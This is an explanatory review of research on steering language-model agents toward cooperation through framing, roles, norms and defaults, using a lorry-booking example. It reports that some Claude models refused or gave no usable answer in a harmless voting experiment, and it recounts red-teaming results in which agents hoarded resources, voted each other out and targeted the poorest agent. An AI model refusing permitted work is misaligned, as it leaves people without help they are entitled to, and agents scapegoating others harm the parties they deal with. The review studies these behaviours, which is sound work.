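# Steering AI agents through social context and norms instead of payoffs

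## What does it mean to steer agents by context and norms rather than payoffs?

A language agent is a software agent that uses a large language model to make decisions. It reads text, such as instructions, messages from others and records of earlier events, and writes text in response. With suitable software tools, it can also place an order, move a meeting or accept a price. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. When one principal owns every agent in a system, somebody has the authority to settle conflicts between them. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which proposes a coordination protocol, describes what changes when the principals are independent. Nobody can decide for everyone, and the agents may follow different goals and safety policies or have reasons to misreport. The paper's examples include agents of competing organisations negotiating a supply-chain allocation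 and agents of competing teams negotiating priority on a shared computing cluster.

There are two broad ways to get such agents to cooperate. One is to change what each principal stands to gain or lose. The other, steering by context, leaves those payoffs unchanged and changes the descriptions, roles, norms or conventions that surround the agent when it decides.

For example, two rival retailers might ship through the same haulier, which has a fixed number of lorry slots each week. Each retailer has a purchasing agent that books slots. (Firms do delegate this sort of work. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examines procurement, where an agent's offers and acceptances directly set its firm's terms.) An agent can book what its firm expects to need, or book extra as insurance. If both book modestly, deliveries run smoothly. If only one hoards, its firm never runs short, but the rival's goods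 sit in the warehouse. If both hoard, lorries leave half empty and both firms are worse off.

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party. The payoffs below come from *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023), which tested several language models on this game. Each cell lists the retailer's payoff first and the rival's second.

| | Rival books modestly (cooperates) | Rival hoards (defects) |
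|---|---|---|
| Own agent books modestly (cooperates) | 5, 5 | 2, 10 |
| Own agent hoards (defects) | 10, 2 | 3, 3 |

Hoarding earns 10 instead of 5 if the rival holds back, and 3 instead of 2 if the rival hoards. Because hoarding earns more whatever the rival does, game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. But if both agents reason this way, each gets 3 when each could have had 5. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate.

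With these payoffs, a lone defector and its victim together collect 12, while two cooperators together collect 10. Agents that met every week could therefore average 6 each by taking turns hoarding, compared with 5 each from steady cooperation. Many textbook versions choose numbers that rule this out, though it makes no difference for a single decision.

### Changing the numbers

Suppose the haulier charges a fine of *f* for hoarding. If the rival books modestly, hoarding yields 10 − *f* and restraint yields 5, so restraint is better once *f* exceeds 5. If the rival hoards, hoarding yields 3 − *f* and restraint yields 2, so restraint is better once *f* exceeds 1. A fine above 5 therefore makes booking modestly the better choice whatever the rival does. At a fine of 6, for example, a lone hoarder gets 4 and two hoarders get −3 each.

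A fine that is too small produces a different game. At a fine of 3, a lone hoarder gets 7 and two hoarders get 0, so each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other. This game is called Snowdrift or Chicken, and each agent would prefer to be the one that hoards.

The retailers could also replace the haulier's fine with a contract that requires a retailer to compensate the other if it alone hoards. A payment above 5 works just as the fine does, and the money stays between the two firms. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language agents, tests contracts of this kind.

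Fines and contracts are tools of mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested parties bring about the wanted outcome. Its advantage is that agents don't have to care about their rivals. Even an agent that considers only its own principal's payoff will book modestly if someone can detect hoarding and collect the penalty.

### Leaving the numbers alone

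Steering by context changes what the agent reads before it books but not the payoffs in the table, so a lone hoarder would still get 10 and its victim 2. The haulier's booking page might describe the slots as a pool that its customers maintain together instead of as stock on sale. The retailer might instruct its agent to act as a member of the local shippers' association. The agent might read that all year the other members have booked only the slots they needed, and that they complain openly about anyone who books more.

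A payoff maximiser, meaning an agent that picks whatever action pays its principal most, would still hoard after learning that the other firms hold back, because the news means only that hoarding will earn 10 instead of 3. The approach therefore depends on agents whose choices respond to something besides payoffs, as language models' choices sometimes have. Lorè and Heydari ran the dilemma 300 times in each of five settings. The 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 always cooperated when the players were two friends, but leaned heavily towards defection when they were company heads or national delegates.

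That result needs a caveat, because the settings differed in more than wording. In the company setting, the model's stated goal was to maximize its firm's profit, and the points measured profit. In the friends setting, the goal was to do whatever most benefited the friendship and the player's own values, and the same four numbers were a subjective score for that. Newer models also cooperate less by default. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defect in single-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning enabled, so a context now has to overcome that default to produce cooperation.

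### Conventions, norms, sanctions and institutions

A convention is a shared way of acting that each person follows because others do, and that could have been different. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) give the example of saying "hello" when answering the phone. Any word would work, but people use this one because of what the paper calls the weight of precedent. The paper's test for whether an artificial agent follows conventions is to edit the agent's memory so that everybody who once said "hello" now says "duck duck duck". If the agent follows conventions, it will start to greet people that way too.

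A convention is enough to steer agents when nobody gains by departing from it. The stag hunt, another game that Lorè and Heydari used, shows why. Two cooperators get 10 each, two defectors get 3 each, a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 2, so a player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates. If *p* is the chance that the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 2 + 8*p* on average and defecting earns 3 + 2*p*, so even a payoff maximiser should cooperate once *p* exceeds one in six. Knowing what others usually do can therefore determine an agent's choice without any change to the payoffs.

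In the prisoner's dilemma, the same knowledge does not change an agent's best choice, since hoarding yields a higher payoff whatever the others do. Leibo and colleagues argue more generally that conventions alone cannot restrain conduct that individuals otherwise favour. That takes a norm, a shared standard of conduct whose violation draws disapproval or punishment. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) draws a similar distinction, using "convention" where interests coincide and "norm" where interests partly conflict and social rewards and sanctions reinforce the pattern. A sanction is any response that discourages or encourages conduct, from a remark to a fine.

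Writers disagree about whether a written rule can be a norm. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) contrasts explicit rules with social norms, which it treats as unwritten, decentralised and enforced through approval, reputation and the choice of whom to deal with. Leibo and colleagues count written rules, including laws, as explicit norms. The broader definition suits language agents better because people usually give an agent a norm by writing it into the text the agent reads.

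An institution is a lasting set of roles, rules and enforcement practices within which agents interact. The shippers' association becomes an institution if it appoints someone to hear complaints about hoarding and keeps a rule for readmitting offenders.

There are four main levers for steering agents by context. Framing is the wording and setting in which a decision is presented, such as the pool that replaced the stock on sale. A role gives the agent a position with its own expected conduct. Sanctioning practices determine which conduct is approved or complained about, and by whom. Shared conventions supply the routine, and without them even agents whose goals don't conflict can waste effort. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a professor's agent and a student's agent had to arrange one meeting, with no guidance on how to communicate. When OpenAI's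 GPT-5.4 ran both, they exchanged 162 messages on average for a task that needs only a few, because they kept thanking and acknowledging each other after booking. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ran one of the two, the average was 19.

### A test for telling the two approaches apart

An intervention changes payoffs if, with every agent's choices held fixed, it would leave any principal with more or less than before. Fines do this, as do contracts that move money between the parties. A new description of the lorry slots leaves payoffs unchanged, so it counts as context. A false warning of a fine that nobody will collect is also context, though it is dishonest and will presumably stop working once the agents or their principals find out. An instruction to value the other party's friendship is context too, because it may change what the agent pursues but the principals still receive the same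 amounts for the same choices.

Disapproval can steer agents through context or through payoffs. Leibo and colleagues define a sanction as an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval, and they hold that it need not reach its target. When one person complains to friends about a third, the friends learn what their group expects, even if the third person never hears of it. On this account, the complaint works by giving information about the norm, with no reward signal involved. Leibo and colleagues concede that all of this could be redescribed in terms of rewards, and defend their account only as the simpler one. For software agents, the distinction depends in practice on what follows from the complaint. A rebuke that just sits in a message log leaves the retailer's payoffs unchanged, but if the haulier reads the log and gives worse slots to firms that attract complaints,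 the rebuke changes those payoffs.

Reputation doesn't change the four payoffs in any one week, but over many weeks it changes what hoarding earns, because later partners can look up the record and refuse to hold back for a known hoarder. Dafoe and colleagues compare reputation to an asset that its owner puts up as collateral. In this dilemma, hoarding against a modest partner gains 5 once. If every later partner then hoards in return, the offender gets 3 a week instead of 5, so after three such weeks it has lost more than it gained. If each week leads to another with probability δ, the expected number of later weeks is δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is the better choice when that number exceeds 2.5, which means δ must exceed 5/7. A reputation that others act on is therefore an incentive, even though it consists only of text about past conduct.

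Mediation, which Tewolde and colleagues also study, is an exception to the test. An agent may hand its decision to a third party whose plan everyone knows in advance. For the two retailers, the mediator could cooperate on behalf of both if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a retailer that delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than hoarding, and when the rival also delegates, it yields 5 rather than 3. The payoffs in the table are unchanged, but a payoff maximiser now has a reason to delegate because it has a new move. It makes sense to class mediation with mechanism design, and to reserve the word "context" for cases in which both the payoffs and the available moves stay the same.

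### Where the idea came from

Dafoe and colleagues wrote their agenda for a December 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They asked AI researchers to look beyond games like chess and go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and to study how agents with partly conflicting interests can improve their joint welfare. They sorted the necessary capabilities into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They included norms under institutions, but gave much space to incentives and mechanisms such as contracts, auctions, voting rules and reputation systems. Reflecting this outlook, they argued that better understanding or communication would not help in the prisoner's dilemma, since both players already know everything relevant, but that a binding commitment by one player to cooperate if and only if the other does would.

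The agenda also took the agents' fundamental preferences as given and left shaping them to alignment research. This suited the agents of the time. Much of the work on how norms emerge used small matrix games, or grid worlds in which agents learned from numerical rewards, so renaming the game would not have changed how the agents behaved.

Later agents read and write ordinary language. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with older agents, which ran on explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans. A language agent's behaviour comes from what the model absorbed in training, refined by prompts, stored memories and other text that its builders supply. These agents also coordinate in natural language, with the ambiguity that formal agent languages were meant to exclude. Anyone who can write a paragraph can therefore alter the description of a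 situation that an agent takes as input. But a fact or norm given in a prompt does not change the model's weights, so it holds only for that session and must be stated again in the next.

### Who decides the context

The model's developer has the widest reach, because training affects every agent that runs on the model. Some of this influence is a by-product of training for other purposes. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes current agents' transparency, agreeableness and eagerness for consensus as useful for general assistance, but warns that these dispositions make an agent predictable and exploitable when it bargains on someone's behalf.

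The deployer, who sets up the agent for a particular job, writes its role and instructions. The deployer may be the principal or a company that sells the agent's services. Either way, it can instruct only its own agents, and the rival retailer writes the prompt for its own. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde grants that prompts urging agents to be considerate can help when model providers and users adopt them, but points out that participants in an open system may not all receive the same moral instruction.

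The operator of a platform where agents meet may have little say over their goals, but it can decide which rules they read on arrival and what they see of one another. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) varied both among agents with separate areas of ownership. When agents were told to request changes to another agent's area only through an administrator, they stopped asking the owner directly, but they also cooperated less. When they could see their peers' messages, they began to volunteer help. An operator can also enforce a convention in software. Chugh and colleagues propose a layer that would require, for example, an acceptance or a counter-proposal after every scheduling proposal. They doubt that training alone could establish such habits, since principals choose and configure their models independently.

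Agents also create context for each other, whether or not anyone planned it. In *SCARCE* (2026), agents that bargained over places in a queue settled on their own scheduling norms, such as giving way to the most urgent deadline. One agent rejected order of arrival as a tiebreaker, arguing that it did not indicate merit and that no earlier round had established it. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) builds this into a simulation in which agents harvest a common resource. The agents receive no payoff table, so they must infer the effects of harvesting and punishing from the results they observe and from each other's behaviour.

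## How much does the description of a situation change cooperation, and does the effect survive rewording?

Of the four levers, framing is the easiest to use, because the haulier only has to rewrite a paragraph on its booking page. Liberman, Samuels and Ross showed in 2004 that people can cooperate at different rates in the same prisoner's dilemma depending on whether its label suggests a community or a market. Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels (2024), in *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments*, built software for running such experiments with language models and tried it on differently framed prisoner's dilemmas. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Grossmann and his co-authors describe the framing effects between machines as strong and similar to what one would expect from experiments with people.

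The haulier needs a strong effect, but it also needs to know whether a slightly different paragraph would have worked as well, because it doesn't control every word that a customer's agent reads.

### How far a new description moves the same game

Lorè and Heydari's experiment, published in a journal in 2024, found very large shifts in cooperation, but the models it tested, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMa-2, are now several generations old. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) revisited the results in *Same Game, Different Story* without running any models themselves. For two of the five settings, a meeting between company heads and a conversation between friends, they read the cooperation rates off the published charts and converted them to approximate counts out of 300. The table shows the share of cooperative choices in the business setting and then in the friends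 setting.

| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% | +70 points |
| Snowdrift | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% | +66 points |
| Stag hunt | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% | +26 points |
| Prisoner's delight | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% | +13 points |

In prisoner's delight, a player earns more by cooperating, whatever the other player does. The changes get smaller from the top of the table to the bottom, which makes sense because a friendly description can add little cooperation when the payoffs already favour it.

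Across all twelve pairs, the friends setting raised cooperation by 0.44 on average. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues give a lower main figure, 0.307, because they multiplied every shift by 0.7 to check that their conclusion would hold even if the effect were much smaller. They warn against treating 0.307 as an estimate of how far they misread the charts.

Even 0.44 probably overstates the effect of wording alone, because the business and friends prompts also gave the model different goals. Changing a model's goals is a stronger intervention than adding a paragraph to someone else's booking page.

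Newer models still react to framing. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models from 11 families a voting problem, 20 times in each of two wordings. Voters who pick A survive regardless, and those who pick B survive only if about half of the voters or more pick B. One wording starts from the individual and says that choosing A means survival; 4.3% of the answers to it were B. The other starts from the group and says that everyone survives if more than half choose B; 68.8% of the answers to it were B.

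Wang and Zhang call B the cooperative option, but their vote is not a social dilemma as defined above. If everybody picks A, everybody survives, so a group that "cooperates" ends up no better off than one that doesn't. A vote for B can only help protect others who also picked B. The swing of 64.5 points is therefore good evidence that wording can reverse a choice, but weaker evidence that it can produce cooperation where a group would gain from it. The texts also differ in what they spell out, since a model given the group wording must infer that A is safe.

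The model families differed a great deal. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, and OpenAI's GPT models went from 9% to 71%. Google's Gemini models reached only 38%. DeepSeek's three models went from 25% to 35%, a change that could be due to chance. Anthropic's Claude models refused or gave no usable answer in more than a quarter of their trials.

Wang and Zhang also compared trials with and without visible reasoning. The group wording raised the share of B choices from 5% to 81% without visible reasoning, but only from nearly zero to 25% with it. They present this comparison as exploratory, and differences between the models in the two sets of trials could explain part of the gap. If the pattern is real, it matters a lot for purchasing agents, because a firm would normally let them reason before they spend its money.

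### Wording, information and rules

A new description can change what an agent knows about a situation as well as how the situation sounds, and these two effects are easy to confuse. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) helps separate them because it tests changed rules, withheld information and plain rewording in the same game.

Three agents hold a total of 12 units of resources, with some splits more unequal than others, and have three rounds to pay enough of them into a common fund to reach a threshold. If the fund is short after a round, a rule decides whether an agent drops out and which one. If it is still short at the end, all the remaining agents drop out. Dropping out represents operational losses such as throttling or shutdown. Chen combined 19 ways of dividing the resources with 12 thresholds to create 228 situations, and ran each under five rules with seven populations, for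 a total of 33,924 games. All the agents in a population ran on the same model.

| Rule | Who drops out after a failed round | Average share of agents lost, lowest to highest population |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Nobody until the end, then everyone | 0% to 41% |
| Random | One agent, by lot | 9% to 40% |
| Vote | One agent, by plurality | 8% to 76% |
| Regressive | The agent with the least | 15% to 71% |
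| Progressive | The agent with the most | 9% to 58% |

These rules change payoffs, because switching from a regressive to a progressive rule changes which agent bears the loss even if no agent changes its contributions. Chen's comparison of the rules is therefore evidence about mechanism design, and the effect is large. The gap between the safest and most dangerous rules within each population ranged from 22 to 58 percentage points.

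No rule was safest for every population, so testing the rules on one model was a poor guide to the others. All-or-nothing did best in six of the seven populations, with essentially no failures in five of those. But the population running on Google's gemini-3-pro lost 41% of its agents under all-or-nothing and only 9% under the progressive rule, which was the most dangerous rule for four other populations. Votes were nearly harmless among agents running on OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-nano but were the deadliest rule among agents running on gpt-5.1, because those agents held back resources to bargain with and voted each other out instead of contributing.

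The finding on the regressive rule came closest to a general result. The rule was never clearly the safest in any situation for any population, and the poorest agent dropped out in 30% to 87% of the games played under it. One starting position, in which the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the threshold is 10, shows why. If nobody contributes in the first round, the agent with 1 unit drops out. The other two can wait because they still hold 11 units together, enough to reach the threshold later. Contributing early is risky for them because an agent that gives too much may become the poorest.

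Chen then kept the rules and payoffs fixed and edited only the text, using gpt-5.1 in 17 of the situations. The most striking edit deleted the sentence that said who would bear the loss. In single-round games, the poorest agent dropped out 81% of the time when the text named it as the loser and 22% of the time when it didn't. Deleting the sentence also raised the agents' first payments from an average of 29% of the threshold to 129%.

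Chen concludes that naming the loser, not the arithmetic of the payoffs, drives the targeting, but the experiment doesn't quite show that. Deleting the sentence that named the loser left the payoffs unchanged, but it also removed the agents' only way to learn whom the rule would hit. Without that sentence, the prompts for the regressive and progressive rules were identical. An agent that doesn't know who will lose can't work out that it is safe to wait, so even a pure payoff maximiser might pay.

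Two other edits come closer to a test of framing. In three-round games, Chen replaced the dramatic language with neutral wording that carried the same information, and the share of games in which the poorest agent dropped out fell only from 87% to 84%. Replacing the agents' competitive goal, to survive and become the richest, with a cooperative one lowered the share to 68%. So for this model, the information the text disclosed mattered far more than its tone, and the stated goal had an intermediate effect. Chen tested these edits only on gpt-5.1, and the other populations might have reacted differently.

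Withholding the information also worked much less well in longer games. Over three rounds, the poorest agent dropped out in 65% of games even when the text didn't name it. This is partly because agents watch who disappears. In 65% of the reasoning records written after a first elimination, the agent explicitly inferred the hidden rule. But this can't fully explain the result, because most of the targeting happened in the first round, before there was anything to observe. Chen's other explanation, that agents lose little by waiting in a longer game, probably accounts for much of the targeting.

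Under the progressive rule, the richest agent has a reason to cover the shortfall itself if it knows it is next to go. When the text hid this, losses under that rule rose by 29 points in repeated play.

The haulier faces a similar choice. If its terms state that the smallest customer's goods stay behind whenever the lorries are overbooked, the larger customers learn that they can safely hoard. Leaving the sentence out might help for a while, but the other agents can work out the rule once the smallest customer's goods have stayed behind a few times, so a lasting remedy requires changing the rule itself.

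### The same default in four wordings

Suppose the haulier's booking form already contains a number when the agent opens it. The agent can overwrite the number, so this default doesn't change its payoffs or available moves. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) measured how strongly such defaults influence language models' choices, and how much that influence depends on the sentence around the number.

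They used two games for four players, each played once. In the extraction game, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. If the group takes *X* tokens in total, each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025*X*. The group does best when *X* is 46, or 11.5 tokens each, which earns every player about 13.2. But at that point a player can earn more by taking more, and this incentive disappears only when everyone takes 18.4 tokens and earns about 8.5. In the contribution game, each player pays between 0 and 30 into a public account. The total must reach 60, so a fair share is 15. If it falls short, everyone loses 90% of their private account.

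The researchers put these games to seven models and added one line, such as a statement that the player's extraction this round is 26. They chose 26 because no way of analysing the game recommends it, so a model that picks it is presumably just following the default. One of four sentences followed:

- a neutral one, which explained that the value was pre-selected and that the player could change it;
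- an explicit one, which told the player to keep the pre-filled value or choose another;
- a permissive one, which ended "select whatever number you prefer";
- an instructive one, which began "The system suggests".

All four leave the player equally free.

Instead of collecting many answers, the researchers read the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers. Their main measure, net pull, is the probability of the default value when the default is present, minus its probability when there is no default:

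net pull = P(value, with default) − P(value, without default)

For example, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, extracted 26 with probability 0.90 under the explicit sentence and 0.00 under the permissive one. Suppose that without any default it would have done so with probability 0.05. Then net pull is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 in the explicit version and 0.00 − 0.05 = −0.05 in the permissive version. A value near 1 means the default raised the probability from near 0 to near 1, a value near 0 means it had little or no effect, and a negative value means it lowered the probability.

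The next table gives the probability of extracting 26 tokens, before subtracting any baseline, for the six models with complete results.

| Model | Neutral | Explicit | Permissive | Instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
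| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.4 seemed to resist defaults with the neutral sentence and follow them with the explicit one, so testing only one wording would have been misleading. Llama, which looks immune in the table, followed a default of 18 almost every time under three of the sentences and never under the permissive one. The effect also varied by game. With the neutral sentence, GPT-5.4's average net pull was 0.63 in the extraction game and 0.04 in the contribution game, while Llama's was 0.35 in the extraction game and 0.97 in the contribution game.

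Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than the choice of model. Their averages support an effect of wording. In the extraction game, mean net pull ranged from 0.42 under the permissive sentence to 0.70 under the explicit and instructive ones. But in the contribution game, Gemma didn't respond to any of the four wordings, while GPT-5.4 mini stayed between 0.55 and 0.66 under all of them. The results better support their more modest claim that susceptibility depends on the combination of model and wording.

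The permissive sentence was the only one with a consistent effect across both games, and it weakened helpful defaults as well as harmful ones. In the extraction game, it reduced the effect of both the default of 26 and the default of 11, which is about the best level for the group. A haulier that pre-fills a modest booking and then stresses that customers may choose any number could weaken the effect of its own default.

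When defaults do affect behavior, the effect can be large. In a matching extraction game, people took an average of 14.4 tokens with no default and 1.5 fewer when the default was 11. The models took 5.5 fewer with that default. A selfish default of 23 had a larger effect on people (5.4 tokens) than on the models (3.3 tokens).

These results cover only a single decision. In the experiment with people, the effect faded over later rounds, and nobody has shown whether it would fade for models. The researchers switched off reasoning in the GPT models and could only include models whose probabilities were available, which excluded Claude and Gemini.

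### Other languages and other units

Firms in different countries may give their agents the same rules in different languages. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Each of five commercial models played against a copy of itself, for 10,000 games in total. No language reliably produced the most cooperation, because the ranking of languages changed from model to model.

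The prompts differ in more than language, however. Their story is a criminal interrogation and the numbers are penalties, so a player should want low ones. The Arabic and Chinese versions describe the numbers as penalties but then tell the player to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues left these templates uncorrected to keep their results comparable with earlier work, and they treat the five versions as five different prompts. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of language from that of wording. A deployer may not be able to separate them either, since a translation nearly always changes more than the language. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from much of the same group, compared English with Vietnamese on three older models and concluded that language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

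Han and colleagues also changed the units by multiplying every penalty by the same number, trying ten values between 0.01 and 1,000. This is like quoting the retailers' payoffs in pence instead of pounds. The multiplication does not change which option is better, so a player who cares only about the penalties should behave the same way. This is a useful test because the correct effect is known in advance to be zero.

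All five models failed the test. Cooperation by xAI's Grok 4.20 ranged from 27% to 91% depending on the multiplier, and GPT-5.4 Nano's ranged from 44% to 68%. Claude Haiku 4.5's varied least, from 37% to 45%. Most of the large changes occurred at low multipliers, where the penalties were fractions. The experiment doesn't show whether the models reacted to the size of the numbers or to the decimal notation.

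The average over the five models varied by only 15 points, less than three of the models varied individually. Much of the movement cancelled out in the average because, in six of the ten pairs of models, one tended to cooperate less at the scales where the other cooperated more.

Changing the units could even reverse the effect of a steering text. Each agent also read a line that described it as either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty in the prompt exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if the line called them selfish. At the larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when the line called them cooperative, while Grok and Alibaba's Qwen3 still cooperated more when it called them selfish. Testing the line on one model at one scale could therefore have been misleading.

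### How to test a steering text

Most of these experiments collected many answers to each prompt but tried only a few prompts, so their estimates are precise only for those prompts. For example, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues give an interval of 0.297 to 0.316 for their 0.307, but it reflects only the chance variation in repeated answers to the same texts, not how results might vary across the many other ways to describe a business meeting.

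A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a tester tries *K* different wordings of the same steering text and collects *n* answers to each. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the cooperation rate from one wording to another, and let *v* be the variance of a single yes-or-no answer, which is at most 0.25. If the wordings are a fair sample of those the agents might meet, the standard error of the average cooperation rate is about

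√(*s*²/*K* + *v*/(*Kn*))

If *s* is 0.2, which is modest by the standards of the default study, 300 answers to one wording give a standard error of about 20 percentage points, although a tester who ignored wording would report 3. Spreading the same 300 answers over 20 wordings, with 15 answers each, lowers the standard error to about 5 points. Collecting more answers to a single wording can't reduce the error that comes from the choice of wording.

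A test report should show the spread and the worst case across paraphrases beside the mean. Suppose two versions of the haulier's paragraph both produce 80% cooperation on average, but across paraphrases one stays between 75% and 85% while the other ranges from 20% to 100%. The haulier should prefer the steadier one, since a rival's agent may read the text in translation, in a summary or next to other instructions. The report should give these figures for each model separately, because an average over models can hide movements in opposite directions, as it did for Han and colleagues.

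Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose a score for this purpose. It compares the distributions of actions that a model produces under different wordings of the same game, using a standard measure of distance between distributions called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions *p* and *q* with midpoint *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2, this is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of *p* and *q* from *m*. It is 0 when the two are identical and log 2 when they don't overlap at all. The score takes the pair of wordings that lie furthest apart:

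*R* = 1 − (largest divergence)/log 2

A model that acts identically under every wording scores 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4's cooperation rate shifts from 0% to 99%, which gives a score of about 0.05, while GPT-3.5's shifts from 9% to 32%, which gives about 0.94.

A high score isn't necessarily good. GPT-3.5 scored well because it rarely cooperated in either setting, and a model that ignored the game entirely would get a perfect 1. Testing a steering text requires two comparisons. The score should be low between the steering text and a neutral description, because the text is useless if it doesn't change behaviour much. The score should be high between paraphrases of the steering text, because rewording should change behaviour very little.

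Paraphrases should change more than adjectives. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues suggest using bare payoff tables; neutral, cooperative and competitive stories; descriptions of roles; and arbitrary new names for the options. The results above support adding translations, different units and different default values. Testers should also check the effect of the order of the material, since Han and colleagues cite research in which a model's accuracy varied with the order of the examples in its prompt. If a paraphrase adds or removes a fact, as when Chen deleted the name of the loser, the tester should record it as a change of information and analyse it separately.

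Montero-Porras and colleagues leave open whether even a large and varied set of prompts would give a stable estimate. This uncertainty is a reason to take the test wordings from text the agents will encounter in use, including forms and messages written by other firms. The results are also specific to the model versions tested. Chen recommends repeating the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the rule changes, and a haulier with a few dozen customers could expect one customer or another to change its agent's model fairly often.

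## Can assigned roles and shared identities make agents cooperate?

A prompt can describe the agent that books the lorry slots as well as the slots themselves. A retailer might give its agent a personality by telling it that it is altruistic. The haulier might make the customers' agents members of a group by telling them that they all belong to one cooperative. The shippers' association might give one agent a role with duties by naming it steward of the slots.

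A personality, a group membership and an office give a model different information, so a model can ignore them in different ways. A personality describes what the agent tends to want, but the model has to work out how many slots an altruist would book. The prompt usually contains a commercial goal too, and the model can follow that instead. Group membership suggests whose interests or habits the agent should share, but a model can treat the group's name as an arbitrary label, especially when acting on it requires giving something up. An office assigns responsibilities, and a model can carry them all out and still hoard if none of them mentions hoarding.

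### Personalities

Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, ran an early test on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They wrote three descriptions for each of four personalities, such as a "selfless philanthropist" for an altruist and a "ruthless equities trader" for a competitor. A control group had a neutral description or none. Each simulated participant played six rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. One partner always cooperated and another always defected. Two more copied the participant's previous move, but one opened with cooperation and the other with defection.

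| Personality | Average share of cooperative choices |
|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% |
| Cooperative | 62% |
| Control | 56% |
| Selfish | 41% |
| Competitive | 34% |

Both personalities shifted cooperation in the expected direction, but the altruistic one raised it only 11 points above the control group's rate, while the competitive one lowered it by 22. The prompt also told the model to act consistently with its role and to earn as much money as possible. These instructions conflict for an altruist, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

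The meaning of "altruistic" also changed between versions. In the two older versions, altruists cooperated less with partners who defected. In the November 2023 version, they cooperated at least 75% of the time with every kind of partner. This would matter to a retailer, because an agent that keeps cooperating with a hoarder earns 2 every week.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and newer models don't reliably follow even the expected direction. As Han and colleagues found, calling a model selfish can make it cooperate more. A single adjective therefore seems a poor way to control a purchasing agent. (Developers can also build character in through training, which raises separate questions.)

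### Membership of a group

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested how a group's name and its past behaviour each contribute to favouritism. Eight agents, split into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold, spent ten rounds dividing points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made separate test decisions, some with the record of those rounds and some without it. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the agent's own group minus the points given to the other group, out of 10. The main comparison covered fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models.

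When agents could not keep any points for themselves, the name alone produced strong favouritism in twelve of the OpenAI models, with a median of about 6 points. The median fell to about 2 when they could keep points. The agents acted on the name mainly when they gave up nothing by doing so, but an agent that refrains from hoarding does give something up.

The agents' history had a larger effect. When giving was costly, ten rounds of shared history increased favouritism by about 3.5 to 8 points in eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models, and the agents extended it to strangers with the same label. Chen then wrote the histories by hand. Favouritism nearly disappeared when the history showed the agent's group treating everyone equally, and it reversed when the history showed the group favouring the other side. Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do. When an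 individual's record conflicted with the group's, most models gave more weight to the individual's.

Chen also reports how many points agents kept, which bears more directly on cooperation than whom they favoured. Without a history, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their 10 points, but with one they kept at most 2.8, in all but two models. For the shippers' association, this suggests that a record of members' restraint would encourage cooperation more than a membership badge would.

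This advice has two limits. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the effect of history on favouritism in OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and sharply reduced it in some other older models. The newest models also mostly split their points evenly, whatever the label or history. GPT-6 Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies, though it reacted strongly when Chen gave it a scripted record of groups that favoured themselves.

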